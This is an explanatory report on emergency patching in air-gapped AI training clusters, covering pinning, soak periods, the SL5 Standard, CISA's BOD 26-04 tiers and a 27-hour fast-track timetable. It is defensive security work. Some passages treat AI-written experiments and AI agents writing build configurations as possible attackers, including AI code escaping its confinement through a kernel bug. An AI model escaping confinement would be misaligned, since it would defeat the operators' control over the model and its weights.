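# Emergency patching in high-security clusters that run pinned, staged software

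## How a pinned, staged cluster takes in software, and why a critical flaw disrupts it

Emergency patching is the installation of a security fix outside an organisation's normal update schedule. It is especially awkward in a high-security computing cluster, a large group of linked machines whose operators deliberately delay new software because they expect attacks from well-funded intelligence services. Some of these clusters train advanced AI models and store their weights, the learned numbers that an attacker could copy to obtain the model.

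Pinning holds every software component at one exact, approved version until someone changes the pin. Staging passes an update through test environments and small groups of machines before the whole cluster gets it. Operators can add a soak period, a deliberate wait between an update's release and its approval, during which other people may discover that it is malicious or broken. The machines then install only from an offline mirror, an internal copy of approved packages and images. This process works well enough for routine updates but badly when somebody publishes a serious flaw in a version the cluster is running, because the fix is also an update and has to wait through the same steps.

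### The pinned layers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July 2026 public draft of SP 800-239 from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the nodes (individual servers) and their accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running models. The storage zone holds datasets and models. Users and outside requests enter through the access zone, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

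The software on each node sits in layers. The lowest is firmware, which is code stored in the hardware itself, including the boot system, the network cards, the GPUs and the baseboard management controller (a small separate processor that lets administrators restart or reconfigure a server remotely). Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant, because firmware runs with high privileges and survives reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the disk. The next layer contains the kernel (the core of the operating system), the drivers that connect it to the accelerators, and toolkits such as Nvidia's CUDA or AMD's ROCm. Containers, which bundle programs with the files they need, form the layer above. They hold language packages, mostly Python libraries such as PyTorch, and each of these depends on further packages.

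Each layer is pinned differently. A lock file pins a language package by version number and hash, while a container is pinned by the hash of its whole image. The kernel and drivers are pinned by the node image, a complete copy of the system disk from which every node starts. The layers also constrain one another. A driver built for one kernel may not load on the next, and a newer PyTorch may need a newer CUDA, which may need a newer driver. An urgent change to one layer can therefore require changes to others.

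Firmware is the layer for which operators have the least guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of widely used security standards, concluded that they were not designed for AI training clusters. It recommended that operators define firmware-update practices to suit the sensitivity of the site. It also noted that few vendors make the hardware for these clusters, so buyers have little leverage over them.

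### One update, from release to running node

Take a hypothetical maintenance release of a container runtime, the program that starts containers on each node. An illustrative timetable might run as follows.

| Day | Step | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public release | Nothing yet; the soak period starts |
| 1 | Intake | Copy the files to an isolated intake area; check signature and hash |
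| 1–5 | Review | Compare the new version with the pinned one; scan it |
| 0–7 | Soak period | Watch for reports of malice or breakage |
| 8–9 | Test cluster | Run real workloads on a few machines |
| 10 | Signing | Approve the release, sign it and place it in the offline mirror |
| 11 | Node image | Change the pin and build a new image |
| 12–20 | Gradual rollout | Restart 1% of nodes on the new image, then 10%, then the rest |

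The intake checks are quick. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A signature shows that the holder of the publisher's private key approved exactly those bytes. Neither check shows that the file is harmless. When attackers poisoned packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, the packages carried valid cryptographic attestations of origin, according to an expert quoted by the software-security company ReversingLabs.

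Reviewers look for problems that a signature check cannot detect. They examine the changed source code, any scripts that run during installation, and the list of dependencies, where any package added since the last version should be explained. The test cluster is used to check whether the release works with the operators' hardware and drivers. The operators then sign the release with their own key, so the nodes need to trust only that key, not the publisher's.

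The offline mirror then serves the approved files inside the closed network. SUSE, a Linux vendor, documents one such arrangement for its management software, in which the container images come wrapped as ordinary packages and a server on the internal network distributes them. The last step is deliberately slow so that a bad image can be caught before it reaches every node. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of a single node can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks.

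The seven-day soak is the only duration in the timetable that reflects observed practice, and that practice comes from open-source projects. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates. It found 251 package configurations with a waiting period. Nearly all of them set one general delay, and 64.3% of that group chose seven days. Waiting periods began as a guard against breakage. Renovate, a similar tool, introduced one in 2019 because publishers on npm, the main JavaScript registry, can withdraw a package within 72 hours. Security became the motive in 2025 and 2026. The choice of seven days is a convention. A talk in the October 2026 programme of OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, started from the observation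 that no evidence-based analysis had yet established how long the wait should be.

### The SL5 Standard as a concrete design

The strictest published design for an AI cluster is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary version 0.1 dated March and posted in May. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the RAND Corporation defined in 2024, and means protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The standard compares such an operation to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, wants US laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within months of deciding to. Current best practice falls short of that level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

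The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines with direct access to the protected models. An enclave runs only software on an approved list, and all code must be tested and signed before it enters. Staff may not write and run code interactively there. Pinning is less strict in the rest of the SL5 network, which can run code that has not passed full human review, including experiments written by AI models, as long as the code stays in confined environments with few privileges.

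Everything from outside first enters what the standard calls a staging area, which corresponds to the intake area in the timetable. This area is physically separate from the internal systems, and data leaves it only after screening. Thiergart and colleagues wrote this rule mainly to counter AI-specific attacks, such as poisoned training data, but it also covers code and configuration files. They also require two authorised people to approve privileged actions (dual authorisation). Each organisation chooses which actions those are, with emphasis on operations that touch the models or the keys protecting them. Signing a software release for an enclave seems an obvious candidate.

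### Known flaws against poisoned updates

A known flaw is an accidental vulnerability that someone has publicly disclosed, usually with a CVE number, its identifier in a shared international list. One example is Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in a Java logging library. A poisoned update is a release to which an attacker has deliberately added malicious code. Running old software exposes a cluster to more known flaws over time, while installing new releases risks bringing in a poisoned update.

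The soak period protects only against malicious releases, and it works well against the common kind, which is discovered quickly. In March 2026 someone took over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group, and npm removed the versions within three hours. An attack the same month on LiteLLM, a library for working with AI models, prompted Willison (2026) to return to the case for waiting in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*. In December 2022, PyTorch was attacked through a malicious dependency named torchtriton, which users took five days to notice and downloaded more than 3,000 times, according to Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats*. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, summarises the argument of William Woodruff, who looked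 at ten such attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week.

Accidental flaws take much longer to come to light. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and the publication of the flaw, so waiting a week or a month reveals almost no accidental flaws.

A longer soak lowers the chance of approving a poisoned release but prolongs exposure to any known flaw the release fixes. Let *d* be the length of the soak in days, *p* the fraction of releases that attackers have poisoned, and *S(d)* the share of poisoned releases still undetected *d* days after publication. Leaving review aside, the chance of approving a poisoned release is *p* × *S(d)*. If the release also fixes a known flaw, and each day without the fix carries a small chance *r* of a break-in through that flaw, waiting adds a risk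 of roughly *r* × *d*. If both kinds of break-in would do equal harm, another day of soak is worthwhile only while *p* × [*S(d)* − *S(d+1)*] is larger than *r*.

In Woodruff's small sample, *S(7)* is about 0.2, so waiting a week removes most of the danger and waiting longer can remove only the remaining fifth. A long soak does little harm for a routine release, because *r* is close to zero. When a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, *r* may be large enough that it is best to install the fix immediately.

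The figure of 0.2 probably overstates how well the soak protects a cluster of this kind, because it describes attacks on the general public, where someone else is hit first. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that the method works only because other people install early. Scanners that inspect packages as soon as they appear partly answer this objection, since they can detect an attack before it has a victim. A patient attacker is harder to counter, because malicious code that lies dormant for a month, or activates only inside one particular network, easily passes a seven-day soak. The adversary in the SL5 Standard is that patient, so the cluster has to rely more on review.

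### When the flaw is critical

Waiting to patch becomes more dangerous once a flaw is disclosed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret. Attack volume rose by up to five orders of magnitude after the flaws became public.

The exposure window runs from a flaw's public disclosure until the operators have fixed the cluster or effectively shielded it. If disclosure and fix appear together on day 0, the timetable above leaves the first nodes exposed for 12 days and the last for 20. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published, so even an instant update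 would have come too late to prevent the first attacks. Roughly 200 newly published flaws joined the list within 31 days. The median delay from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

Exploitation dates like these tend to run late, so the median may overstate how much time a 20-day process has. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, working from other catalogues, found that 2,401 of their 3,756 exploitation dates only recorded when a catalogue listed the flaw, and that attacks had often begun much earlier. The median may also understate the time an air-gapped cluster has, because a third of Garrity's exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind websites, which attackers reach over the internet. Attackers can't reach an air-gapped cluster that way. They would have to come through an insider, data carried across the gap, or code already running in the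 looser part of the network, and a published kernel flaw would help them in each case.

Most flaws can wait for the normal update process. VulnCheck's additions in that half-year amounted to only 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that Dependabot, a tool built for ordinary developers, already exempts security updates from its waiting period.

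A pinned cluster cannot simply copy that rule, because the soak is only one of its delays. News of the flaw must also cross the air gap, because a scanner inside can detect only the flaws listed in the last database that someone carried in. The fix may exist only in the newest release, while the cluster is pinned several versions back. This distance is technical lag, which is how far installed software is behind the newest available version in time, versions or unfixed flaws. Upgrading to that release brings in every other change made since the pinned version, and those changes can introduce new faults. For example, regreSSHion, a 2024 flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH, was an old bug that an update had reintroduced. Operators may therefore prefer a backport, a security fix applied to the older version without the other changes. They can also reduce the risk in the meantime with a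 compensating control, a measure that blocks or limits exploitation until the fix is installed, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. If neither is enough, they need an emergency exception, an authorised departure from the normal review and soak period to install one urgent fix.

The SL5 Standard sets no rule for such exceptions. It contains no patching deadline or procedure for urgent fixes, and it omits SI-2, the flaw remediation control in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues present the standard as a partial overlay on that catalogue, limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They expect later revisions to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for classified cloud systems, so the gap reflects the order of drafting more than a decision against exceptions. The standard's closest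 guidance is a sentence from NIST's commentary on dual authorisation, in which NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Until a later revision appears, operators who follow version 0.1 must write their own emergency rule.

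## Deciding which flaws qualify for an exception

Operators who write their own emergency rule must first decide which flaws it covers. If every release labelled a security fix may skip the soak period, an attacker can bypass it by giving a malicious release that label. A rule that covers almost nothing leaves a working exploit usable for the 12 to 20 days of the routine timetable. The decision depends on whether the cluster contains the flawed component, whether an attacker can reach it, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and how much control a successful attack gives.

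### Finding the component

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Researchers nicknamed them PHP2Shell. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package, and how to check that it was installed.

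Some commercial products included their own copies of PHP. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Cisco's list of affected products included a login gateway and that Oracle's included the Solaris operating system. Oracle added its backup software only on 26 October, five days after the fix came out, and Cisco was still investigating several other products that day. Customers who waited for those lists could not have fixed everything within three days.

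A pinned cluster ought to do better, because its lock files and image hashes already record most of what it runs. Operators can use them to generate a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of every component and its version, and search it as soon as an advisory appears. These records have gaps where somebody else assembled the software, as with firmware, vendor appliances and libraries compiled into larger programs (the hidden copies that made Log4Shell so hard to find). CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reported attacks on a flaw in Google's compression library Brotli. Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, could then only advise readers to ask their vendors whether their products included the library.

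A fix can usually wait for the normal process if no running program loads the vulnerable library or if nothing an attacker controls reaches it. On an ordinary network, operators can largely determine whether a flaw is urgent by checking which machines face the internet.

### Scores, predictions and the KEV catalogue

Three public measures help with the remaining questions. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. Both PHP flaws scored 9.2. The score doesn't measure attackers' behaviour, so it can't identify the few severe flaws that they will use.

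EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its model is trained on attacks that sensors have recorded, mostly on the open internet. A high score is a good reason to patch quickly, but a low score is weak evidence that an intelligence service targeting a single cluster won't use the flaw.

The KEV catalogue is CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reported that the agency counts attempted as well as successful exploitation. A listing therefore proves that attackers are interested in a flaw, but not necessarily that any have succeeded. That is probably enough to trigger an exception.

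All three measures can arrive late. A mid-2026 vulnerability list from SANS, a security training organisation, included significant flaws that had no score yet, and some that were not yet in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public register. A flaw enters the KEV catalogue only after someone sees an attack and reports it. Operators of an air-gapped site can avoid the added wait for data to cross the gap by keeping a copy of the inventory outside it and comparing advisories with that copy. The copy needs strong protection, because an attacker could use it to learn which published flaws to try.

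It seems safer to start considering an exception when a vendor issues an advisory or a credible exploit report appears, and to make pessimistic assumptions where data is missing. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, similarly requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence to the contrary.

### The tiers of BOD 26-04

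The most detailed public rule for ranking flaws by urgency is CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive to federal civilian agencies dated 10 June. It sets deadlines by four variables. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines them as follows:

- *Publicly exposed*: untrusted or unauthenticated parties can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
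- *In KEV*: CISA has listed the flaw in its catalogue.
- *Automatable*: attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them.
- *Technical impact*: total if the attacker gains full control of the software or can read everything on the system, and partial if the attacker gains less.

The sixteen combinations produce these deadlines, in calendar days:

| | Automatable, total | Automatable, partial | Not automatable, total | Not automatable, partial |
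|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days | 3 days + forensic check | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days + forensic check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

Accounts of the directive disagree about what triggers the three-day deadline. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, mentions that deadline only for flaws that meet all four conditions. The full table lists five combinations that trigger it, including one that needs no KEV listing and another that applies to machines the public cannot reach.

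"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, with no limit in days. The wait is short for a cluster that rebuilds its node image every month, but it could be most of a year for one that freezes its image throughout a long training run.

The forensic check exists because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when the flaw is listed in the KEV. Within two hours, an agency works out whether the check applies and which systems it covers. Between hours 2 and 24, its staff save volatile data, which is held in memory and lost when a machine is switched off, and only then install the fix. They analyse the evidence on the second day, and on the third they write a report and decide whether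 to escalate. The order matters in a cluster whose nodes update by restarting from a fresh image, because the restart would wipe the memory that investigators need.

BOD 26-04 replaced two older directives, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. DePinto and Wang write in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* that under BOD 19-02, agencies ranked flaws on internet-facing systems mainly by CVSS score. CISA created the KEV catalogue in 2021 with BOD 22-01. Agencies must start following the new timelines by 7 December 2026, although CISA was already attaching three-day deadlines to KEV entries in October.

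The directive does not bind private AI laboratories. It covers federal civilian agencies and applies to contractors only through their contracts. It also excludes national security systems, including the classified systems whose baseline the SL5 Standard is expected to adopt. A laboratory can still borrow the directive's tiers. The routine timetable in the previous section patches the last nodes on day 20, well within the 60-day deadline. A 14-day deadline falls in the middle of that rollout, so operators would have to compress some steps. A three-day deadline requires a full emergency exception.

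Wiley's lawyers called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They also complained that CISA gave no guidance for flaws that attackers exploit before the KEV listing, or for flaws that have no patch. The complaint about unlisted flaws is only partly fair, since an automatable, total-control flaw on an exposed machine has a three-day deadline whether or not it is listed. The lack of guidance for flaws without a patch is a real problem for pinned clusters. For instance, PHP's maintainers fixed PHP2Shell only in version 8.2 and later, so anyone pinned to an older version had no official fix to install.

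### Lowering the urgency without a patch

FedRAMP also lets cloud providers mitigate a flaw instead of fully remediating it, as long as attackers can no longer automate its exploitation or reach it over the internet. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. Providers who miss that date can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, and then lose it.

The directive's table gives a rough idea of how much extra time such a measure would allow. An automatable flaw that gives total control of an exposed server and is not in the KEV catalogue has a three-day deadline. Cutting the server off from the internet extends the deadline to 60 days, and also making the exploit impossible to automate extends it to the next upgrade. Once CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, neither measure alone changes the deadline, and the two together extend it only to 14 days. FedRAMP also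 holds providers to CISA's deadlines for KEV flaws unless they have valid technical reasons to depart from them.

Other rules for locked-down systems treat isolation differently. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, gives utilities 35 days to assess a new security patch under its standard CIP-007-6. They then have another 35 days to install it or write a dated plan for mitigating the flaw. The standard has no shorter deadline for flaws under attack. Australia's Essential Eight is a government list of baseline defences. At its highest maturity level, the November 2023 edition requires organisations to patch operating systems within 48 hours if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, including on servers that do not face the internet. The Australian rule is the better model for a cluster whose operators expect attackers to get inside.

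### How quickly exploitation follows

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 cover hundreds of flaws together, whereas the PHP flaws can be followed day by day. The last column of this table measures time from the release of the fix, as the routine timetable does.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | A researcher at the security firm Calif reports the flaws to PHP | – |
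| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted exploit | −4 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes | 0 |
| 24–25 October | Researchers confirm that exploits work | 3–4 |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalogue | 5 |
| 29 October | Deadline for federal agencies | 8 |
| 2 November | A cluster on the routine timetable fixes its first nodes | 12 |
| 10 November | The same cluster fixes its last nodes | 20 |

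*PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon could not tell whether the attempt of 17 October would have worked on a real system. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the fixes were out. Good evidence of success came on 24 October, when a researcher at the AI company Perplexity described attackers gaining control of honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract them.

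In between, Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws and then withdrew the claim, and Sophos retracted a report of successful exploitation. Waiting for solid proof would have delayed an operator by three days, and waiting for the KEV listing by five.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, pointed out that the mass attack many people feared had not come by the end of October. The October fix turned out to be incomplete, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that a new set of PHP patches included a correction to it. A cluster on the routine timetable would have finished installing the original fix nine days earlier.

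AI played a part in this case, mostly before disclosure. One of the bugs had come up in a 2024 security audit. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix kept stalling because PHP's developers knew of no way to run code through the bug and worried that a fix would break other software. In 2026 Calif's team built working exploits with help from AI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. If several defenders could find them independently, attackers with similar tools presumably could too.

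There is less evidence that AI shortens the time between a patch and an attack. In its directive, CISA wrote only that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have. DePinto and Wang, of the monitoring company Datadog, wrote that attackers can now build an exploit for a flaw in hours or minutes, but they gave no data. The shorter median delay that VulnCheck found in 2026 fits the claim but doesn't show that AI was the cause.

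The PHP case can't settle the matter either, because other things sped up the attackers. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Chainguard, which distributes hardened software images, released images containing the fix before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

In 2024, "no known way to exploit this" was an honest assessment of the PHP bug, but within two years it was wrong. Operators who defer patching a flaw on those grounds should record the reason and review the decision whenever somebody publishes new exploit research.

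### One flaw on two machines

Another PHP flaw from the same year serves as a worked example. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544 (GCVE-0-2026-17544)* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, describes an error in *bccomp*, a function that compares large numbers. An attacker who supplies a specially crafted number can make PHP write outside the memory set aside for it. The record appeared on 30 July 2026. CISA added its assessment the same day, reporting no known exploitation and rating the flaw as automatable with total impact.

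Suppose a laboratory runs PHP on a server that takes requests from outside users over the internet and on a monitoring node with no internet access.

1. *Is the component present?* The flaw affects PHP 8.4 before 8.4.24 and PHP 8.5 before 8.5.9. If the monitoring node is pinned to 8.3, this flaw doesn't concern it and the exercise stops there. Assume that both machines run 8.4.20.
2. *Can the public reach it?* The server is exposed and the node is not.
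3. *Is anyone exploiting it?* It is not in the KEV catalogue.
4. *What does an attacker gain?* Total control, by a method that attackers can automate.

The server falls in the three-day tier and the node in the 60-day tier, so counting from 30 July, their deadlines would be 2 August and 28 September. The server therefore needs an emergency exception, while the node can get the fix through the ordinary process weeks before its deadline.

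Now suppose that on 10 August CISA sees attacks and adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue. The node's deadline immediately moves up to 13 August, and a forensic check is required, even though nothing about the node has changed. On the routine timetable, the fix would be signed and built into an image by then, but the rollout would only just have begun. Operators of isolated machines therefore need to check the catalogue every day, and it helps to start reviewing such fixes early even when the first deadline looks comfortable.

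### Whether isolation is a safe reason to wait

The monitoring node got its 60 days because the public can't reach it. The public can't reach any component in an air-gapped cluster, so public exposure is no help in ranking them. Judging by exposure also misses the more likely attacks, which come through an insider, a compromised job or a malicious file and don't require a public network.

CISA added eight flaws to the KEV catalogue between 26 and 29 October 2026. Lee's summary of them includes four that an attacker could plausibly use without an internet connection to the target.

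| Flawed software | What the attacker needs | Possible source in an isolated cluster | CISA's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | A foothold on the machine, which the flaw can help turn into full control | A compromised job | 3 days |
| GitLab, which stores code and runs automated builds | A crafted search pattern in a build configuration | An insider, or an AI agent that writes configurations | 3 days |
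| Brotli | A crafted compressed file or stream | Imported data | 14 days |
| VMware ESX, which runs virtual machines | Administrator access, which then allows some unlogged actions | A corrupt administrator | 14 days |

The Brotli flaw is awkward because the machines that screen incoming data may have to decompress it first, which would make them the first to process a malicious file. The ESX flaw is more serious in a weight enclave than it looks to most organisations. Only administrators can exploit it, but a dishonest administrator is one of the main threats to an enclave, and colleagues would rely on the logs to catch one.

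Those four flaws were at least in the catalogue. The directive gives much lower priority to a flaw that nobody has seen exploited. For example, a kernel bug might give any program on a machine complete control of it, with exploit code already public but no reported attacks. The directive would put this bug in the slowest tier, to wait for the next upgrade, because it isn't in KEV, the machine isn't exposed, and an attacker can't fully automate an attack that requires a foothold first. Yet an unreviewed experiment on the looser part of an SL5 network could use such a bug to escape its confinement.

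CISA's approach to local flaws makes sense for the agencies it serves, but not for a cluster that runs other people's code or a model's code. In August 2026 it gave agencies 14 days to patch an old flaw in *libuser*, a Linux library for managing accounts, but only three days for remote flaws listed around the same time. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) explained the difference by noting that an attacker could use the *libuser* flaw only with existing access to the machine. Code running on the cluster always has that access.

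A KEV listing is also a poor guide to which flaws a state intelligence service is exploiting. It depends on someone noticing an attack and reporting it, and a service with a good exploit will try to prevent that.

Dropping the exposure question altogether would probably do more harm than good, because isolation still makes attacks harder. An attacker outside an air gap can't scan the cluster or retry a failed exploit at will, and has to get the stolen weights back out. If operators treated every component as exposed, they would also make many more exceptions, and each one gives up some of the protection that the soak period provides.

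Operators would do better to ask whether any person, program or file they do not fully trust can supply input to the component. The answer will be yes for the machines that screen imports, the servers where staff submit jobs, and nodes that run unreviewed code. It will more often be no for an enclave node that runs only reviewed, signed software and reads only screened data. Operators can then use this answer in place of "publicly exposed" in the directive's table and leave the rest of the table unchanged.

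The deadline for patching the imaginary kernel bug now depends on the node. On nodes that run unreviewed experiments, it moves from the next upgrade to 14 days, which is short enough to force a faster rollout. If CISA lists the bug, the deadline for those nodes drops to three days, with a forensic check. On enclave nodes, the patch can wait for the next upgrade unless CISA lists the bug, in which case it is due within 14 days of the listing.

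## The fast-track path from advisory to approved fix

For a flaw in the three-day tier, operators have 72 hours to complete work that takes 20 days on the routine timetable. They need part of that time for the rollout, because the nodes must restart and many will be running long jobs. The approved fix should therefore be in the offline mirror within little more than a day.

Operators can only move that fast if they make most of the decisions beforehand. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, published in 2022, argues that organisations can't assess every new flaw from scratch and need to plan their responses in advance. It also recommends automation, and specifically mentions flaws under active attack. For a pinned cluster, that means a written procedure with a named role for each step, people on call to fill those roles, more than one engineer who can build the node image,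 and build and test tools that staff already use for routine updates.

### Twenty-seven hours to the mirror

In this example, the developers of the container runtime from the routine timetable announce a flaw that lets a program escape its container and take full control of the node. CISA has already added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. On nodes that run unreviewed experiments, the fix is due in three days, with a forensic check. The hours below are illustrative and count from when the advisory arrives.

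| Hours | Step | Who acts | What they check or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Advisory | Security engineer on call | Confirm that the advisory is genuine; search the inventory for the affected version |
| 1–3 | Decision | Heads of security and operations | Decide whether the flaw qualifies, which form of fix to use and when it is due |
| 3–5 | Fetching | Intake staff | Copy the source code, release files and signatures into the isolated intake area |
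| 5–6 | Authentication | Intake staff | Check the signature against a key already on file, and the hash against a second source |
| 6–14 | Review of the difference | Two reviewers | Read every changed line, installation script and new dependency |
| 14–17 | Rebuild | Build engineer | Build the package and the node image from the reviewed source |
| 17–25 | Shortened test | Operations staff | Try the exploit, run real jobs and return to the old image |
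| 25–26 | Approval | Two authorised people | Read the record of every earlier step |
| 26–27 | Signing and release | The same two people | Sign the package and image; place them in the mirror |
| By day 14 | Full review | Reviewers who took no part in the exception | Complete whatever the fast track left out |

NIST also lists avoiding the risk as an alternative to patching, for example by uninstalling the vulnerable software. If the cluster can do without the component, removing it closes the hole without bringing in new code. The cluster in this example cannot do without the runtime, so the two heads open an exception and record their reasons, the deadline and the checks they are postponing.

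NIST advises organisations to confirm that a patch is authentic before testing or installing it, because it may come from a rogue source or have been altered in transit. The key used to verify the patch has to be one the operators already hold. A key downloaded from the same page as the release would prove very little, since an attacker who replaced the release could have replaced the key too. If the publisher has changed its key that week, the intake staff should stop and find out why, even under a deadline.

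An urgent fix is in one respect easier to review than a routine update, because the reviewers know what the change is supposed to do. They can check whether each changed line helps close the vulnerability. If a fix for a container escape changes a network address or adds an installation script, that change needs a very good explanation.

The build engineer then compiles the source that the reviewers read, because nobody would know whether the publisher's ready-made program matched it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes how the company controls software on its own clusters, sets out a strict version of this step. Google's build system runs in an environment closed off from the employees who request builds. For each build, it produces a signed certificate that lists the sources, dependencies, build settings and hashes of the finished files. In the fast track, the engineer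 also builds the node image before the test, rather than after signing as in the routine timetable, so that the test covers exactly what the nodes will run.

In eight hours of testing, staff can start the image on each main type of node, run a short training job, save its state and load it again. If exploit code is available, they can also try it on an isolated machine, where it should work on the old image and fail on the new one. They would skip multi-day performance runs and the less common combinations of hardware and drivers.

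Staff can do the forensic check during this work. CISA's schedule calls for saving volatile data between hours 2 and 24, and no node restarts into the new image before hour 27. When the fix enters the mirror, 45 hours remain for the rollout.

The full review is the step most likely to be forgotten. Red Hat, a Linux vendor, warns that temporary workarounds have a similar problem. Once the immediate pressure is off, the real patch loses priority, and by the time it arrives nobody remembers which systems needed it. The company recommends making the patch a required step in the same automated workflow that applied the workaround. Operators could also make the postponed review a required step and give each exception an expiry date. If the review isn't finished by then, the mirror would stop supplying the package to newly built images. Nodes that already run the fix should keep it, because removing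 it would bring back the flaw.

### Which steps to shorten

A routine update reaches the mirror on day 10, after 240 hours. The fast track saves 213 hours, mainly by dropping the seven-day soak, shortening review from four days to eight hours, and cutting back the tests. Authentication, approval and signing together take three hours. Checking that the nodes can return to the old image might take another hour, and logging takes almost no time if the tools do it automatically. Skipping all of these safeguards would save about four hours out of 72, and each omission would help an attacker get malicious code approved.

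The soak is the obvious step to cut when attackers are already using the flaw, and some of its protection remains without it. If the release and the advisory came out together, the fix is at least a day old when it enters the mirror. That delay would have been long enough to avoid the malicious axios versions, which npm removed within three hours. Users took five days to notice the malicious torchtriton package, so it would have got through unless the reviewers caught it.

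Cutting back the tests is a harder choice. NIST says that longer testing lowers the risk of disruption but gives attackers more time, and can still miss problems. It adds that organisations can largely control the disruption a patch causes, but not the disruption that follows a break-in. A bad image on a training cluster is serious because it can stop a run that has been going for weeks. The run can usually restart from its last saved state, but nobody can make stolen weights secret again.

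Two-person approval takes only one hour in this timetable, so it can stay in place during an emergency. If approvers are hard to reach at night, a larger rota solves the problem without letting one person admit software alone.

Operators also need a way back if the new image fails. Amazon's Bottlerocket, a Linux distribution for running containers, provides one. Bottlerocket's *Updates* explains that an update downloads a complete system image to a second disk partition, and the node switches to that partition when it restarts. AWS's *Bottlerocket FAQs* add that operators can return to the previous version in a single step. The old image still contains the flaw, so any node that goes back to it needs other protection until a better fix arrives.

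NIST recommends checking after the rollout that the patch is still installed, since somebody may uninstall it or restore an old version from a backup. It also suggests watching for changes in the software's behaviour, which might reveal that the patch itself was compromised. This monitoring matters more after an emergency exception than after a routine update, because fewer people have examined the code.

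### A new release, a backport or a home-made patch

The eight hours set aside for review are enough only if the fix is small. Its size depends heavily on whether the operators move to the newest release, take a vendor's backport for their version, or patch the pinned source code themselves.

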